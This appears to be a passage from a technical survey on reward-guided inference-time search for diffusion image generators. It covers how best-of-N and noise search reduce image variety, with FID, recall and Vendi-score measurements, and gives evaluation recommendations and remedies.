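Both methods depend on judging unfinished images, which current reward models do badly. *Keystone* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on the blurry previews that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium produces at step 8 of 40, using pairs in which only one image would end up matching the prompt. Guessing would pick the right preview 50% of the time. ImageReward picked it 52% of the time for prompts about counting, and HPSv2.1 picked it 50% of the time for colours and 52% for positions. When scores are this close to random, resampling discards particles almost at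 random, so the set loses variety and gains little reward.

Early mistakes also do more damage because the first steps determine much of the final image. Fan and colleagues changed the noise at a single step of a ten-step sampler. A change at step one or two altered whether the finished image matched the prompt far more often than a change at steps four to seven. A search that resamples early therefore removes whole compositions. With infinitely many particles, later weights would correct the error, but a search with four particles cannot recover a composition once all of them have lost it.

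### What a guarantee depends on

These results hold whether or not the search used gradients. A deterministic generator's image depends only on its noise, so two searches that find the same noises return the same images.

Gradient methods can stay closer to the noise prior than gradient-free search. In the gradient-based version of their search, Ma and colleagues rescale the noise after each update to keep its length typical. Ramesh and Mardani's gradient-free search has no such correction. After 20 moves at their setting, the variance of the noise is on average 30% too high. For Gaussian noise with 12,288 entries, that excess variance gives a KL divergence from the standard Gaussian of about 231 nats. Best-of-256 on finished images gives a KL divergence of 4.55 nats.

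Gradient-based steering can also target the tilted distribution. *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that adding the reward's gradient to the sampler is not enough to follow the intended path to that distribution. The usual correction is to reweight and resample particles, as Feynman–Kac steering does, and the corrected method has the same limit as a gradient-free one.

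The effect on the distribution depends on the selection pressure, which is set by the number of candidates, the number of rounds and the temperature, and on the distance between the noises the search uses and the noise prior. Best-of-N draws every candidate's noise from the prior, so that distance is zero, but its selection pressure grows with $N$. In the lighthouse example, a gradient-guided sampler that reached the tilted distribution at $\tau = 0.1$ would still render 27% of its lighthouses as paintings. Best-of-16, which uses no gradients, would render about one in 65,000 that way.

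## Testing the claim that gradient-free search keeps the distribution

Ramesh and Mardani argue that every search in their paper, from best-of-4 to their own ε-greedy method, will "avoid mode collapse and ensure distributional guarantees" and poses no threat to what FID measures, because the searches need no gradients and run only at generation time. They support this by citing the Demon paper by Yeh and colleagues. They also show images for prompts that work against the reward, such as a black lizard when the search maximises brightness, and count these as evidence that no mode collapse occurred. A good picture of a black lizard shows that the search still followed the prompt, but it would take many pictures for the same prompt to show whether the search keeps drawing the same lizard.

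Ma and colleagues, whose zero-order search is a baseline in Ramesh and Mardani's experiments, had already tested this claim on ImageNet. As the search tried more noises, recall fell and FID eventually got worse. Neither would have worsened if gradient-free search kept the distribution.

### Where the claim comes from

Yeh and colleagues compare Demon with five other methods in a table. The quoted words are from its caption, where they define a column called "divergence control". In the version below, DRaFT is the method of Clark and colleagues, DPOK is another way of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and DPO fine-tunes on pairs of preferred and rejected images.

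| Method | When it acts | Works without the reward's gradient | Divergence control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOK | Training | Yes | Yes |
| DDPO | Training | Yes | No |
| DPO | Training | Yes | Yes |
| DRaFT | Training | No | No |
| DOODL | Generation | No | No |
| Demon | Generation | Yes | Yes |

DDPO needs no reward gradient and DOODL leaves the weights unchanged, but both lack divergence control. So neither property is enough on its own to control divergence, even according to the source that Ramesh and Mardani cite. Demon is the only method in the table with both properties, and the proof behind its "yes" for divergence control covers only one of its two versions.

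Demon combines the random noises of each sampling step into one, as described earlier, and rescales the result to the typical length $\sqrt d$. With $K$ noises $z_k$ and estimated rewards $r_k$, the version with the proof, Boltzmann Demon, uses

$$z^* = \sqrt d\;\frac{\sum_k b_k z_k}{\big\|\sum_k b_k z_k\big\|}, \qquad b_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}} .$$

According to the paper's Lemma 4, this version has the same distribution as the base model's ordinary random sampler when the temperature $\tau$ is infinite and the sampling steps are small enough. The guarantee holds because the reward has no influence at infinite temperature, where every exponent is zero and all $K$ noises get the same weight. The sum of these independent Gaussian noises points in a random direction, and rescaling gives it the typical length of a single Gaussian noise. Over many small steps, such noises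 add up to Gaussian noise, as in the ordinary sampler.

As $\tau$ falls to zero, all the weight goes to the candidate with the highest estimated reward. Best-of-N and ε-greedy search also always take the highest-scoring candidate, which is the opposite extreme from the case the lemma covers. Yeh and colleagues recommend $\tau = 0$ for Boltzmann Demon because it works best at that value. With SDXL as the generator, the aesthetic score was 6.30 at $\tau = 1$ and 7.28 at $\tau = 0.01$. Their proof that Boltzmann Demon does not lower the expected reward, apart from numerical error, also assumes $\tau = 0$.

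The other version, Tanh Demon, generally scored higher and produced the Demon results compared earlier with DOODL's. Its weights are $b_k = \tanh((r_k - \bar r)/\tau)$, where $\bar r$ is the average of the $K$ estimates. Lemma 4 does not apply to it. The reward steers the sampler at any temperature, and raising $\tau$ does not prevent this, because for large $\tau$ the weights become proportional to $r_k - \bar r$ and the rescaling cancels $\tau$.

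Another of the paper's lemmas implies that Tanh Demon changes the distribution. Under idealised assumptions, the finished image always scores higher than the average reward the base model would reach from the same unfinished image. For example, if the base model would turn an unfinished lighthouse into a photograph (reward 0.6) or a painting (reward 0.5) with equal probability, the average reward is 0.55, so Tanh Demon would always produce the photograph.

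The same assumptions, which treat the reward as depending on a noise only through its component in one direction, give a rough size for the shift. In the weighted sum, the candidates' components along that direction add up, while the rest mostly cancel. With $K = 16$, the combined noise lies nearly four standard deviations along the favoured direction at every step, compared with 1.8 for the best of 16 separate noises. Its length is still typical, so a check on length would not reveal the shift. The measured scores also suggest a large change, since their standard deviation fell from 0.95 to 0.07 when Demon optimised ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

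### An average brightness of 0.98

Ramesh and Mardani say that the all-white and single-colour images described earlier appear only with rewards that ignore the prompt, and that a smaller step size λ prevents them. Their main results suggest that these images may also appear at the step size they recommend. The table gives average rewards for their ImageNet model and for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Beam search keeps the few most promising unfinished images at each step, and tree search tries combinations of noises across steps.

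| Method | Brightness, ImageNet model | Class probability, ImageNet model | Brightness, Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Beam search | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Tree search | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Zero-order search | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| ε-greedy search | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With λ = 0.15, in the middle of the range that Ramesh and Mardani found best, ε-greedy search produced 36 images of random ImageNet classes with an average brightness of 0.98. Each image has 4,096 pixels, so if the background is pure white, that average allows about 77 black pixels per image, fewer than in a nine-by-nine patch.

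The near-blankness of these images is inferred from their average brightness alone, a figure Ramesh and Mardani do not discuss. The images could still have contained faint pictures, since a pale object with a brightness of 0.9 could cover nearly a fifth of each one. But images from plain sampling have an average brightness of 0.50, and a set of blank or very pale images would almost certainly have a poor FID against ImageNet photographs. Stable Diffusion's images stayed much further from white, so the effect also depends on the generator.

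Every search in the table is gradient-free and leaves the weights unchanged, but the searches change the output by very different amounts. With the same 1,440 function evaluations per ImageNet image, zero-order search reaches a brightness of 0.61 and ε-greedy search reaches 0.98.

The class-probability column is closer to practical use, since few people want white images. The class-probability reward depends on the requested class, so by Ramesh and Mardani's account it should be safe. ε-greedy search raised the probability from 0.38 to 0.99, but they did not measure how varied the images within each class remained. Ma and colleagues did measure this when they searched with similar rewards.

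### FID under best-of-N

Ma and colleagues used SiT-XL, a diffusion-type model that makes 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet pictures, with a deterministic sampler. For each picture they drew a random class label, tried up to 256 noises and kept the one whose image the verifier scored highest. Each candidate took 50 function evaluations and the final image another 250. With 256 candidates, each image took 13,050 evaluations, and the 50,000 images used to compute one FID took about 650 million. That is about nine times the 72 million that Ramesh and Mardani would have needed for the same number of images.

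The verifiers were two classifiers, one built on CLIP and the other on DINOv2 features. Each scored how strongly an image matched the requested class. As the search tried more candidates, precision and the Inception Score kept rising while recall fell. Past a certain number of candidates, FID began to rise too. Ma and colleagues describe this as mode collapse. They attribute it to the chosen noises fitting the verifier's quirks and clustering in the regions it scores highest, and they think the clustering harmed FID more.

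A one-feature example shows how FID can improve before it gets worse. Suppose the feature is normally distributed across real images, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Across generated images it has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.5, because the generator also makes poor images that lie far from any real one. The verifier gives higher scores to images with values closer to 0.

| Candidates per image | Standard deviation of kept images | FID |
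|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

Choosing the better of two images removes most of the poor ones and almost corrects the spread. Choosing from four also discards much of the variety of real images, and FID returns almost to its value without search. With 16 candidates, FID is nearly three times as bad. A paper could therefore accurately report the search as an improvement if it tested only two candidates, or as harmful if it tested only 16.

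The Inception Score doesn't detect this loss because it ignores variety within a class, and the list of random labels already guarantees variety between classes. Whichever noises the search picks, about one image in a thousand is still a goldfish. The average prediction therefore stays spread over all the classes, and the score depends mostly on how confident the classifier is about each image. In the earlier two-class example, predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 gave a score of 1.45. If a search raises the classifier's confidence to 0.99, the score rises to 1.89. Ma and colleagues searched with verifiers that reward this confidence, so the loss could show up in recall and FID but not in a rising Inception Score.

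### Local search and a verifier that scores the set

Ma and colleagues compared best-of-N with two searches that stay closer to each image's random start. One was zero-order search. The other, search over paths, works as follows:

1. Draw several starting noises and run the sampler on each until the images are partly finished.
2. Add fresh noise to each unfinished image in several different ways, which creates variations of it.
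3. Run the sampler forward again by slightly more than the added noise set it back, and score a prediction of each finished image.
4. Keep the best few and repeat until sampling ends, then choose the best finished image.

Both local searches reduced but did not eliminate the damage to FID, while the Inception Score kept rising. With large steps, zero-order search reached the highest Inception Score of the three step sizes tested, but its FID began to rise after about 1,000 function evaluations.

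Using the verifier's gradient made little difference to performance. Ma and colleagues also tested a search that follows the gradient of the verifier, a DINOv2 classifier, back to the starting noise. They estimated that each step takes three times as much compute as a step of zero-order search. At roughly equal compute, the gradient search converged faster than zero-order search, but it had no significant lead as compute increased.

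The best search method depended on the score. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of small and large generators, zero-order search gave the best FID and best-of-N gave the best Inception Score, both with the same DINOv2 verifier. On DrawBench, where they scored images only one at a time, Gemini rated best-of-N images above those from both local searches with each of the four verifiers. An evaluator using only the DrawBench scores would choose best-of-N, the search that lost the most variety on ImageNet.

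They also tried a verifier that judges the whole set, with the same best-of-N search. It keeps a running mean and covariance of the Inception features:

1. Generate 1,024 images without any selection and compute the statistics of their features.
2. Generate several candidate batches of new images, and for each batch compute the FID that the set would have if it joined.
3. Add the batch that gives the lowest FID, update the statistics and repeat until the set holds 50,000 images.

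In the lighthouse example, suppose the running set has six photographs and four paintings, and each photograph has a feature value of +1 and each painting −1. Half of the real images are photographs and half are paintings. Adding another photograph would raise the FID from 0.040 to 0.076, and adding a painting would lower it to 0.008, so the verifier selects the painting. A verifier that scored photographs higher would select the photograph every time.

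FID improved substantially as this search tried more candidates. It used the same generator and gradient-free search algorithm as the CLIP and DINOv2 tests. Only the verifier differed, so the choice of verifier determined whether a long search improved or worsened the set's FID.

An FID verifier is not yet a practical remedy. Ma and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, because a search seldom has access to the metric used to evaluate its results. The FID it achieves is not independent evidence of better images, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed with their reweighted faces. Someone who wants a single picture also has no running set to compare it with. But the experiment supports Ma and colleagues' conclusion that a more fundamental solution would use verifiers that account for the population.

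### What the search leaves intact

Search has an advantage over reward fine-tuning even if it changes the distribution of images. The images that Ma and colleagues selected could have come from the pretrained model, and their held-out scores on DrawBench barely fell.

Other per-image measurements are consistent with this. Precision rose on ImageNet. On DrawBench, Gemini gave FLUX.1-dev's images an average of 97.04 out of 100 for internal consistency both without search and after 64 rounds. Its originality rating rose from 67.58 to 75.38, but Gemini rated each image separately, so the rating could not reflect similarity between images.

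Search also made the images match their prompts more accurately. Ma and colleagues tested FLUX.1-dev on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark in which other models check whether an image has the requested colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects. They used 1,800 prompts and two images per prompt.

| Verifier | Colour | Shape | Texture | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
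| Aesthetic score | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| CLIPScore | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Searching with ImageReward improved every category, so, as in fine-tuning, some of the variety that search removed must have been mistakes. The aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, helped little and lowered the texture score. Comparing the distance between the two images for each prompt, with and without search, would also have been a simple check of variety.

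The claim is strongest for best-of-N, which can make an image at most $N$ times likelier. With 256 candidates, that limit still allows the collapse seen on ImageNet. Searches that adjust noise step by step, such as ε-greedy search, have no such limit. Ramesh and Mardani report that plain sampling averaged a brightness of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.01 over repeated generations. Images with a brightness near 0.98 are far outside what that sampler normally produces, even though the weights are the same.

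### Measurements from 2026

*Flash-BoN* (2026) also found that the choice of verifier affects how much variety survives. It ran best-of-N on text prompts for up to 300 seconds per prompt. With ImageReward as the verifier, the average ImageReward score jumped from 0.33 to about 1.22 within the first batch of candidates and then stayed flat. The paper's explanation is that the search quickly reaches a narrow band of images that ImageReward scores highly, and all later ones get nearly the same score. The chosen images converged on one style regardless of the prompt, while other verifiers, including some based on the vision-language model Qwen, chose images that varied more and followed their prompts better. ImageReward was still the best verifier in the T2I-CompBench table, so a verifier can make images more accurate while also making them look alike.

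Similarity between images for different prompts is a separate fault from repetition within one prompt. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) draws a related distinction between generators that fail to produce some kinds of image in the dataset and generators that return nearly the same picture for a fixed prompt. Repetition within a prompt is common in distilled generators, which are trained to produce an image in only a few steps, so some of their variety may be gone before any search begins. An evaluator should therefore compare results with and without search on the same generator, because a comparison with real images would attribute variety lost in distillation to the search.

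*NoiseRater* (2026) found the same pattern of precision, recall and FID as Ma and colleagues, but in training. Its method scores several candidate noises for each training example and trains the model on the highest-scoring one. With more candidates, precision and density rose while recall and coverage fell, and FID was worse with eight candidates than with four, measured on 50,000 generated and 50,000 real images. This is only indirect evidence about search, because selecting noises during training changes the model's weights.

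The same paper tested a gentler form of selection, which trained on all four candidates and weighted each by its score. This gave the best FID of the versions tested, 59.42, with a recall of 0.221 and a coverage of 0.453, compared with 0.232 and 0.459 for ordinary training. It therefore kept almost all the variety, much as soft best-of-N does in theory, but used more compute per training step. Training on the noises with the lowest scores lowered both precision and recall, so the scores carry information about quality and do more than trade variety for realism.

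A search can also shift a chosen property of the images without changing the generator's weights. *ProxySearch* (Kim and Lee, 2026) sets target values for brightness and contrast. It draws 64 noises, makes a rough image from each with a fast one-step version of the generator, and keeps the eight noises whose images come closest to the target. It then runs the full generator on those eight and keeps the image with the highest content reward. On FLUX.1-dev, the average distance to the target fell by 21% to 23%, from 0.302 to 0.233 in one run, while the content reward barely changed.

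Kim and Lee also selected images by the content reward alone. The average distance to the brightness targets was almost the same with 8 candidates (0.304) as with 64 (0.306), but this test could hardly have detected a change in brightness. It averages over a bright target of 0.72 and a dark one of 0.22, and the average distance is 0.25 for every brightness between them. For example, an image at 0.5 is 0.22 from one target and 0.28 from the other, and an image at 0.6 is 0.12 and 0.38 away. All the selected images could therefore have moved to the same brightness without changing the average. Measuring the spread of brightness across images for the same prompt would have shown whether an ordinary reward search leaves brightness as it was.

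A search that compares images with each other can preserve or increase variety. One existing approach, described in *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization*, generates a large pool of images and picks a subset that balances the quality of each image with the distances between them. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) instead optimises a batch of starting noises together for a diversity objective. It reports more varied images for a fixed prompt than earlier methods produced, on several generators. Starting from pink noise, which has stronger coarse patterns, further increased variety for both its own method and the methods it compared.

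These methods also work at generation time, so a search with fixed weights can either narrow or widen the range of images. Picking a subset from a large pool takes extra time, which matters most for fast generators. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* points out that a large pool of candidates cancels much of the time that distillation saves.

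## Running an evaluation that covers both the image and the set

### What should change, and compared with what

A search can narrow or widen the range of images, so an evaluator should first list what the method should change and what it must leave alone. A search for correct object counts should raise the share of images with the right number of objects without changing the mix of styles and viewpoints. ProxySearch, Kim and Lee's method, should change brightness and contrast but not the content reward, so their main table reports both. Each item on the list needs a score that responds to it. For the mix of styles, that score has to be computed on a set of images.

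The right reference set depends on the question. Real images, preferably of the same classes or prompts, are the reference for testing whether generated images look real. The base model's images for the same prompts are the reference for measuring how far the method has moved the generator, and *DiverseGRPO* (Liu et al.) uses FID this way. Many evaluations need both references, since a search that discards poor images moves the output away from the base model's images and towards real photographs.

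The evaluator should generate two sets of images with the base model from different noise, use one as the reference, and score the other like any competing method. That score shows how large the metric is when the model has not changed. When the reference is a set of real photographs, scoring a held-out set of real photographs gives the equivalent baseline.

### Prompts, repeated images and equal compute

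It helps to choose the prompts before tuning the method and to keep some for the final test. Zhang and Liu used eight images for each of 200 prompts, which is enough for a first check of repetition. If the method is a search, the eight images should come from eight complete runs, each with its own random start and one image kept. The eight best candidates of a single run are a different sample, and they matter only if users will see them together. *Flash-BoN* reports that methods with more varied candidates also return better images, with a correlation of 0.75, but this does not show how varied the returned images were.

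Competing methods should also get equal compute, and counting function evaluations is not enough because it leaves out the compute used by the verifier. In the *Flash-BoN* tests, breadth-first search, which scores many unfinished images, came out slightly ahead of best-of-N when both used the same number of evaluations on a small generator, Wan 2.1 1.3B. When both had the same time, best-of-N won. On FLUX.1-dev with up to 300 seconds per prompt, the average score over the whole time range was 0.60 for best-of-N, 0.57 for zero-order search and 0.44 for breadth-first search. Papers should therefore report seconds per image on named hardware as well as function evaluations. Kim and Lee report both, and their method adds 16% to the function evaluations but about 24% to the time.

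Giving every method the same starting noises removes some of the luck from a comparison. For example, Kim and Lee's baseline chooses among the first eight of the 64 noises that their method screens.

For best-of-N, an evaluator can reuse one pool of images across budgets and selection rules. With 512 images per prompt, for example, eight groups of 64 give eight best-of-64 outputs, and eight groups of 16 or 4 from the same pool give the outputs for smaller budgets.

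### What to report

A complete report has five kinds of score:

- the optimised reward;
- held-out rewards;
- a population metric, with its reference set, feature network and number of images;
- precision and recall, or density and coverage;
- variety within each prompt.

The reward that guides the search should not also be the main evidence that the search works. When the same model selected and scored the images, *Flash-BoN* measured gains of 270% for ImageReward, 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether the image matches the prompt. When general vision-language models selected the images instead, all three scores rose by only 6% to 14%.

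The report should also include how often candidates tied. When a vision-language model rated images from 1 to 10 in the *Flash-BoN* tests, more than 80% of prompts had a tie for the highest score, and about 30% had 20 or more candidates sharing it. The choice among tied candidates is random, so a search can preserve variety because its verifier's scores barely narrow down the candidates.

Plotting all these scores against the search budget can show where FID starts to rise or a held-out reward stops rising. A single setting can fall on either side of that point. Plotting quality against variety, with one point for each setting, also helps to compare two methods. In *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation*, Parmar, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) draw such curves for several ways of sampling, so a reader can compare variety at equal quality.

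### Measuring variety within a prompt

A search usually runs separately for each prompt, so it can make the images for each prompt more like one another while the whole set stays varied because the prompts differ.

Suppose one feature has a variance of 1 across the test set, with 0.9 from differences between prompts and 0.1 from differences between images for the same prompt. If the search returns the same picture every time for a given prompt, the total variance falls only to 0.9, and FID against the original set rises from 0 to (1 − √0.9)², or about 0.003. These small rises add up over thousands of features, so a collapse can still show in FID on ImageNet, where a label such as "goldfish" leaves much of the image unspecified. The signal is weaker with detailed prompts because they specify more. A diversity score computed within each prompt would fall to zero with either kind of prompt.

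The simplest such score is the average distance between pairs of images. For $B$ images of one prompt,

$$D = \frac{2}{B(B-1)} \sum_{i<j} d\big(f(x_i), f(x_j)\big),$$

where $f$ is a feature network such as DINOv2 or DreamSim and $d$ is a distance, often one minus the cosine similarity. The evaluator averages $D$ over prompts. Its scale depends on the network, so only values from the same network are comparable.

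Average distance becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If a generator makes $m$ completely different kinds of image equally often, two random images differ with probability $1 - 1/m$, which is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. The Vendi score, introduced by Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, doubles each time. It starts from a table $K$ of similarities between every pair of images, with 1 on the diagonal. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_B$ are the eigenvalues of $K/B$, then

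$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

The eigenvalues add up to 1, so the formula treats them like the shares of different species in a population. The score is 1 when all images are identical and $B$ when none resemble each other. Suppose we have eight lighthouse pictures, each a photograph or a painting, with similarity 1 between pictures of the same kind and 0 between pictures of different kinds. Four photographs and four paintings score 2, seven photographs and one painting score 1.46, and eight photographs score 1. The maximum score is the set size $B$, so only scores from sets of the same size are comparable.

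*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) gives the Vendi Score an "order" parameter that sets how much rare kinds of image count. It recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring variety and infinite order for spotting duplicates. The set with one painting scores 1.92 at order 0.1, where the painting counts almost fully. The same set scores 1.14 at infinite order, where the seven similar photographs dominate.

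A Vendi score computed over all prompts together can hide repetition within each prompt. Friedman and Dieng prove that if images for different prompts have nothing in common, the score for $m$ equally sized groups is $m$ times the geometric mean of the groups' own scores. With one image per prompt, each group scores 1 and the overall score is $m$, even if the generator makes nearly identical images whenever a prompt is repeated.

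Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, show that the pooled score can also rank sets the wrong way round. One of their two sets contained many breeds of dog and bird made from similar prompts. The other had the same dog and bird in many scenes, because the prompts described many scenes. The Vendi score was higher for the second set. Their conditional version splits the score into two factors,

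$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \text{Conditional-Vendi} \times \text{Information-Vendi},$$

where the second measures how strongly the images depend on the prompts. The first factor was higher for the set with many breeds. It compares images across similar prompts and needs no repeated images, which helps when only one image per prompt exists. Repeated images answer the question more directly.

These scores only partly match what people mean by variety. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of four-image sets with known answers and asked which set was more diverse. People were right 30% of the time when the question was general and 82.5% when it named an attribute, such as the material of a chair. With eight images per set, they were right only 53.3% of the time when the question named the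 attribute, and 77.9% when they were also asked to count the distinct kinds first. The Vendi score, with a well-chosen feature network, agreed with people on about 65% of comparisons, and on 80% when the models differed more. A small difference in Vendi score is therefore weak evidence of a difference in variety. If a particular attribute matters, such as the species of a tree, it is better to count how many kinds appear in each set.

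### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. An evaluator runs best-of-N on 200 prompts and keeps eight images per prompt, so each column covers 1,600 images. For each prompt, the base model's images have a mean optimised reward of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the reward row is calculated from these values. The Vendi row is calculated from the distance row, assuming that every pair of images for a prompt is equally similar.

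| Score (invented) | Base model | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised reward | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Held-out reward | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| KID × 1,000, against real images | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| KID × 1,000, against other base images | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
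| Distance within a prompt | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score within a prompt (at most 8) | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Best-of-64 has the largest gain in the first row, 46%, so a paper that printed only that row would recommend it. The other rows show that it has a lower held-out reward than best-of-16, is further from real images than the base model, and halves the distance between images for the same prompt. Best-of-4 improves on the base model in quality and realism and reduces that distance by about an eighth.

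The best n for best-of-n sampling depends on how many different images the user needs. Someone who wants a single poster could choose best-of-16, which has the highest held-out reward. A designer who wants eight different drafts would do better with best-of-4.

The whole table needs a pool of 102,400 images. At 30 function evaluations per image, that is 3.1 million evaluations, less than 5% of the 72 million that Ramesh and Mardani would have needed for a standard FID.

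### What the patterns mean

| Pattern | Likely meaning | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and precision up, recall and within-prompt variety steady | The images improved | Human votes, or a test such as GenEval |
| Rewards and precision up, recall down | The search keeps typical images and drops unusual ones | A smaller budget or weaker selection |
| Optimised reward up, held-out rewards flat or down | Reward hacking | Look at the highest-scoring images |
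| Recall and FID steady, within-prompt variety down | Each prompt gets near-copies, and the mix of prompts hides it | Vendi score for each prompt |
| Within-prompt variety down, prompt accuracy up | Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes | Measure distance among correct images only |
| Distance from the base model up, within-prompt variety steady | The method changed the style without repeating itself | Compare the change with the stated aim |
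| Within-prompt variety up, held-out rewards or precision down | Some of the new variety consists of broken images | Look at the lowest-scoring images |

Recall can fall because a method's outputs have collapsed or because they have moved to a style that the reference set lacks, such as illustrations judged against photographs. The within-prompt scores need no reference set, so they help distinguish the two causes.

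### Cutting the cost

**A pilot can use a smaller model.** *Flash-BoN* tested generators of three sizes, and best-of-N beat all three guided searches on each. Depth-first search beat zero-order search on the smallest generator but lost to it on the other two. A small model can therefore show the main effect, but not the order of methods with similar results. Candidates can also take less computation than final images. Ma and colleagues found little gain from spending more than 50 generator evaluations on each ImageNet candidate, while the final image took 250.

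An evaluation can use fewer classes, such as 50 ImageNet classes with 100 generated images each. That takes 5,000 images, a tenth of the usual number, and gives twice as many per class. The reference set must then contain only those 50 classes, and the score is not comparable with published ones.

A kernel distance such as KID or CMMD is worth using, because a few thousand images can be enough to detect a large change. Both are noisy at that sample size, so they need error bars. A report that uses CMMD should give the kernel width.

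An evaluator can compute a confidence interval for the difference between two methods by drawing prompts at random with replacement, recomputing the difference, repeating this 1,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the results. Resampling single images would make the interval too narrow, because images for the same prompt resemble each other. Kim and Lee ran a pilot with 50 prompts and two brightness targets for each. Their method was 1.0 point ahead on GenEval, with an interval from −3.5 to +5.5, so the pilot could not rule out a loss of three points. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many prompts.

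### Restoring lost variety

The easiest remedy is to select less strongly, by using a smaller $N$ or soft best-of-N. In the lighthouse example, soft best-of-N kept far more paintings than ordinary best-of-N. An evaluator can test both methods on the saved pool.

Searches that adjust the noise can take smaller steps, since staying near the random starting noise reduced the damage to FID in Ma and colleagues' ImageNet tests. Local search also gives up little reward. When ImageReward guided the search on DrawBench, zero-order search, which is local, raised the ImageReward score from 0.97 to 1.50, compared with 1.58 for best-of-N.

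*Inference-Time Search Using Side Information for Diffusion-Based Image Reconstruction* (2025) proposes that particle methods resample less often, and only within small groups, because frequent resampling fills the set with copies of a few high-reward candidates. If eight particles compete only in fixed pairs, each pair always leaves a descendant, so at least four starting points survive. The paper's method changes the groups as sampling proceeds, which strengthens selection but weakens this guarantee.

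#### Choosing or optimising a whole set

None of these remedies gives the search a reason to prefer a varied set. Parmar and colleagues provide one with a gradient-free method called group inference. From $M$ candidates it picks the $K$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i} u_i + \lambda \sum_{i<j} b_{ij},$$

where the sums run over the chosen images, $u_i$ is the image's CLIP similarity to the prompt, $b_{ij}$ is the DINOv2 distance between two images and $\lambda$ sets the weight of variety. Suppose the pool has plenty of both kinds of lighthouse, with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and a distance of 1 between a photograph and a painting. A set of four with $k$ photographs scores $0.6k + 0.5(4-k) + \lambda k(4-k)$. The best set has four photographs if $\lambda$ is below 0.033, three if it is between 0.033 and 0.1, and two above 0.1.

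To save compute, group inference discards half the candidates at each early step, judging them by the network's preview of the finished image. Cutting 64 candidates to four this way takes 184 network evaluations instead of 1,280. On generators that use many steps, the previews' scores after five steps correlated above 0.7 with the finished images' scores. Fan and colleagues got poor results from previews, but they tested whether a preview predicts a correct image, not whether it predicts the same model's later score.

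In a user study on FLUX.1-dev, people compared group inference with particle guidance, which pushes images apart during sampling. They judged group inference's sets more varied 81% of the time and its single images better 79% of the time. Against interval guidance, which applies guidance only during some of the steps, the shares were 53% and 58%. Group inference can only choose from the images the base model makes. For example, FLUX.1-schnell produced only red cars for "A photo of a Ferrari", so every set group inference chose contained only red cars.

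*It's Never Too Late* changes the noises themselves by following the gradient of a loss that combines each image's quality, the variety of the batch and a penalty for noise of unusual length. The table compares the two methods on sets of four images, where the highest possible Vendi score is 4.

| Generator | Method | DreamSim distance | Vendi score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | Independent samples | 0.262 | 2.00 | 0.284 |
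| SDXL-Turbo | Group inference | 0.336 | 2.77 | 0.273 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Noise optimisation | 0.457 | 4.00 | 0.292 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Independent samples | 0.307 | 2.01 | 0.304 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Group inference | 0.413 | 2.47 | 0.296 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Noise optimisation | 0.446 | 2.75 | 0.293 |

Noise optimisation used HPSv2 as its quality reward, and its variety objective uses similarities of the same kind as the Vendi score. Diversity, like quality, needs to be measured with a metric that the method did not optimise, so DreamSim distance is the fairest column for the comparison. It rose by 74% on SDXL-Turbo and 45% on FLUX.1-schnell.

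#### Rewarding variety during training

The *DiverseGRPO* bonus depends on how common an image's kind is. The method clusters the $N$ images made for a prompt and gives each image in a cluster of size $n_k$ the reward

$$R = Q + 0.7\sqrt{N/n_k},$$

where $Q$ is the ordinary reward. In the lighthouse example, photographs earn 0.1 more than paintings, but their bonus shrinks as they become more common. The two effects balance when photographs make up about 55% of the output, whereas the ordinary reward alone would push the share to 100%. The method also holds the first four sampling steps close to the base model, since those steps decide most of the variety. With HPSv3 as the reward, Liu and colleagues measured a within-prompt distance of 0.185, against 0.163 for ordinary GRPO, and held-out scores were slightly higher too.

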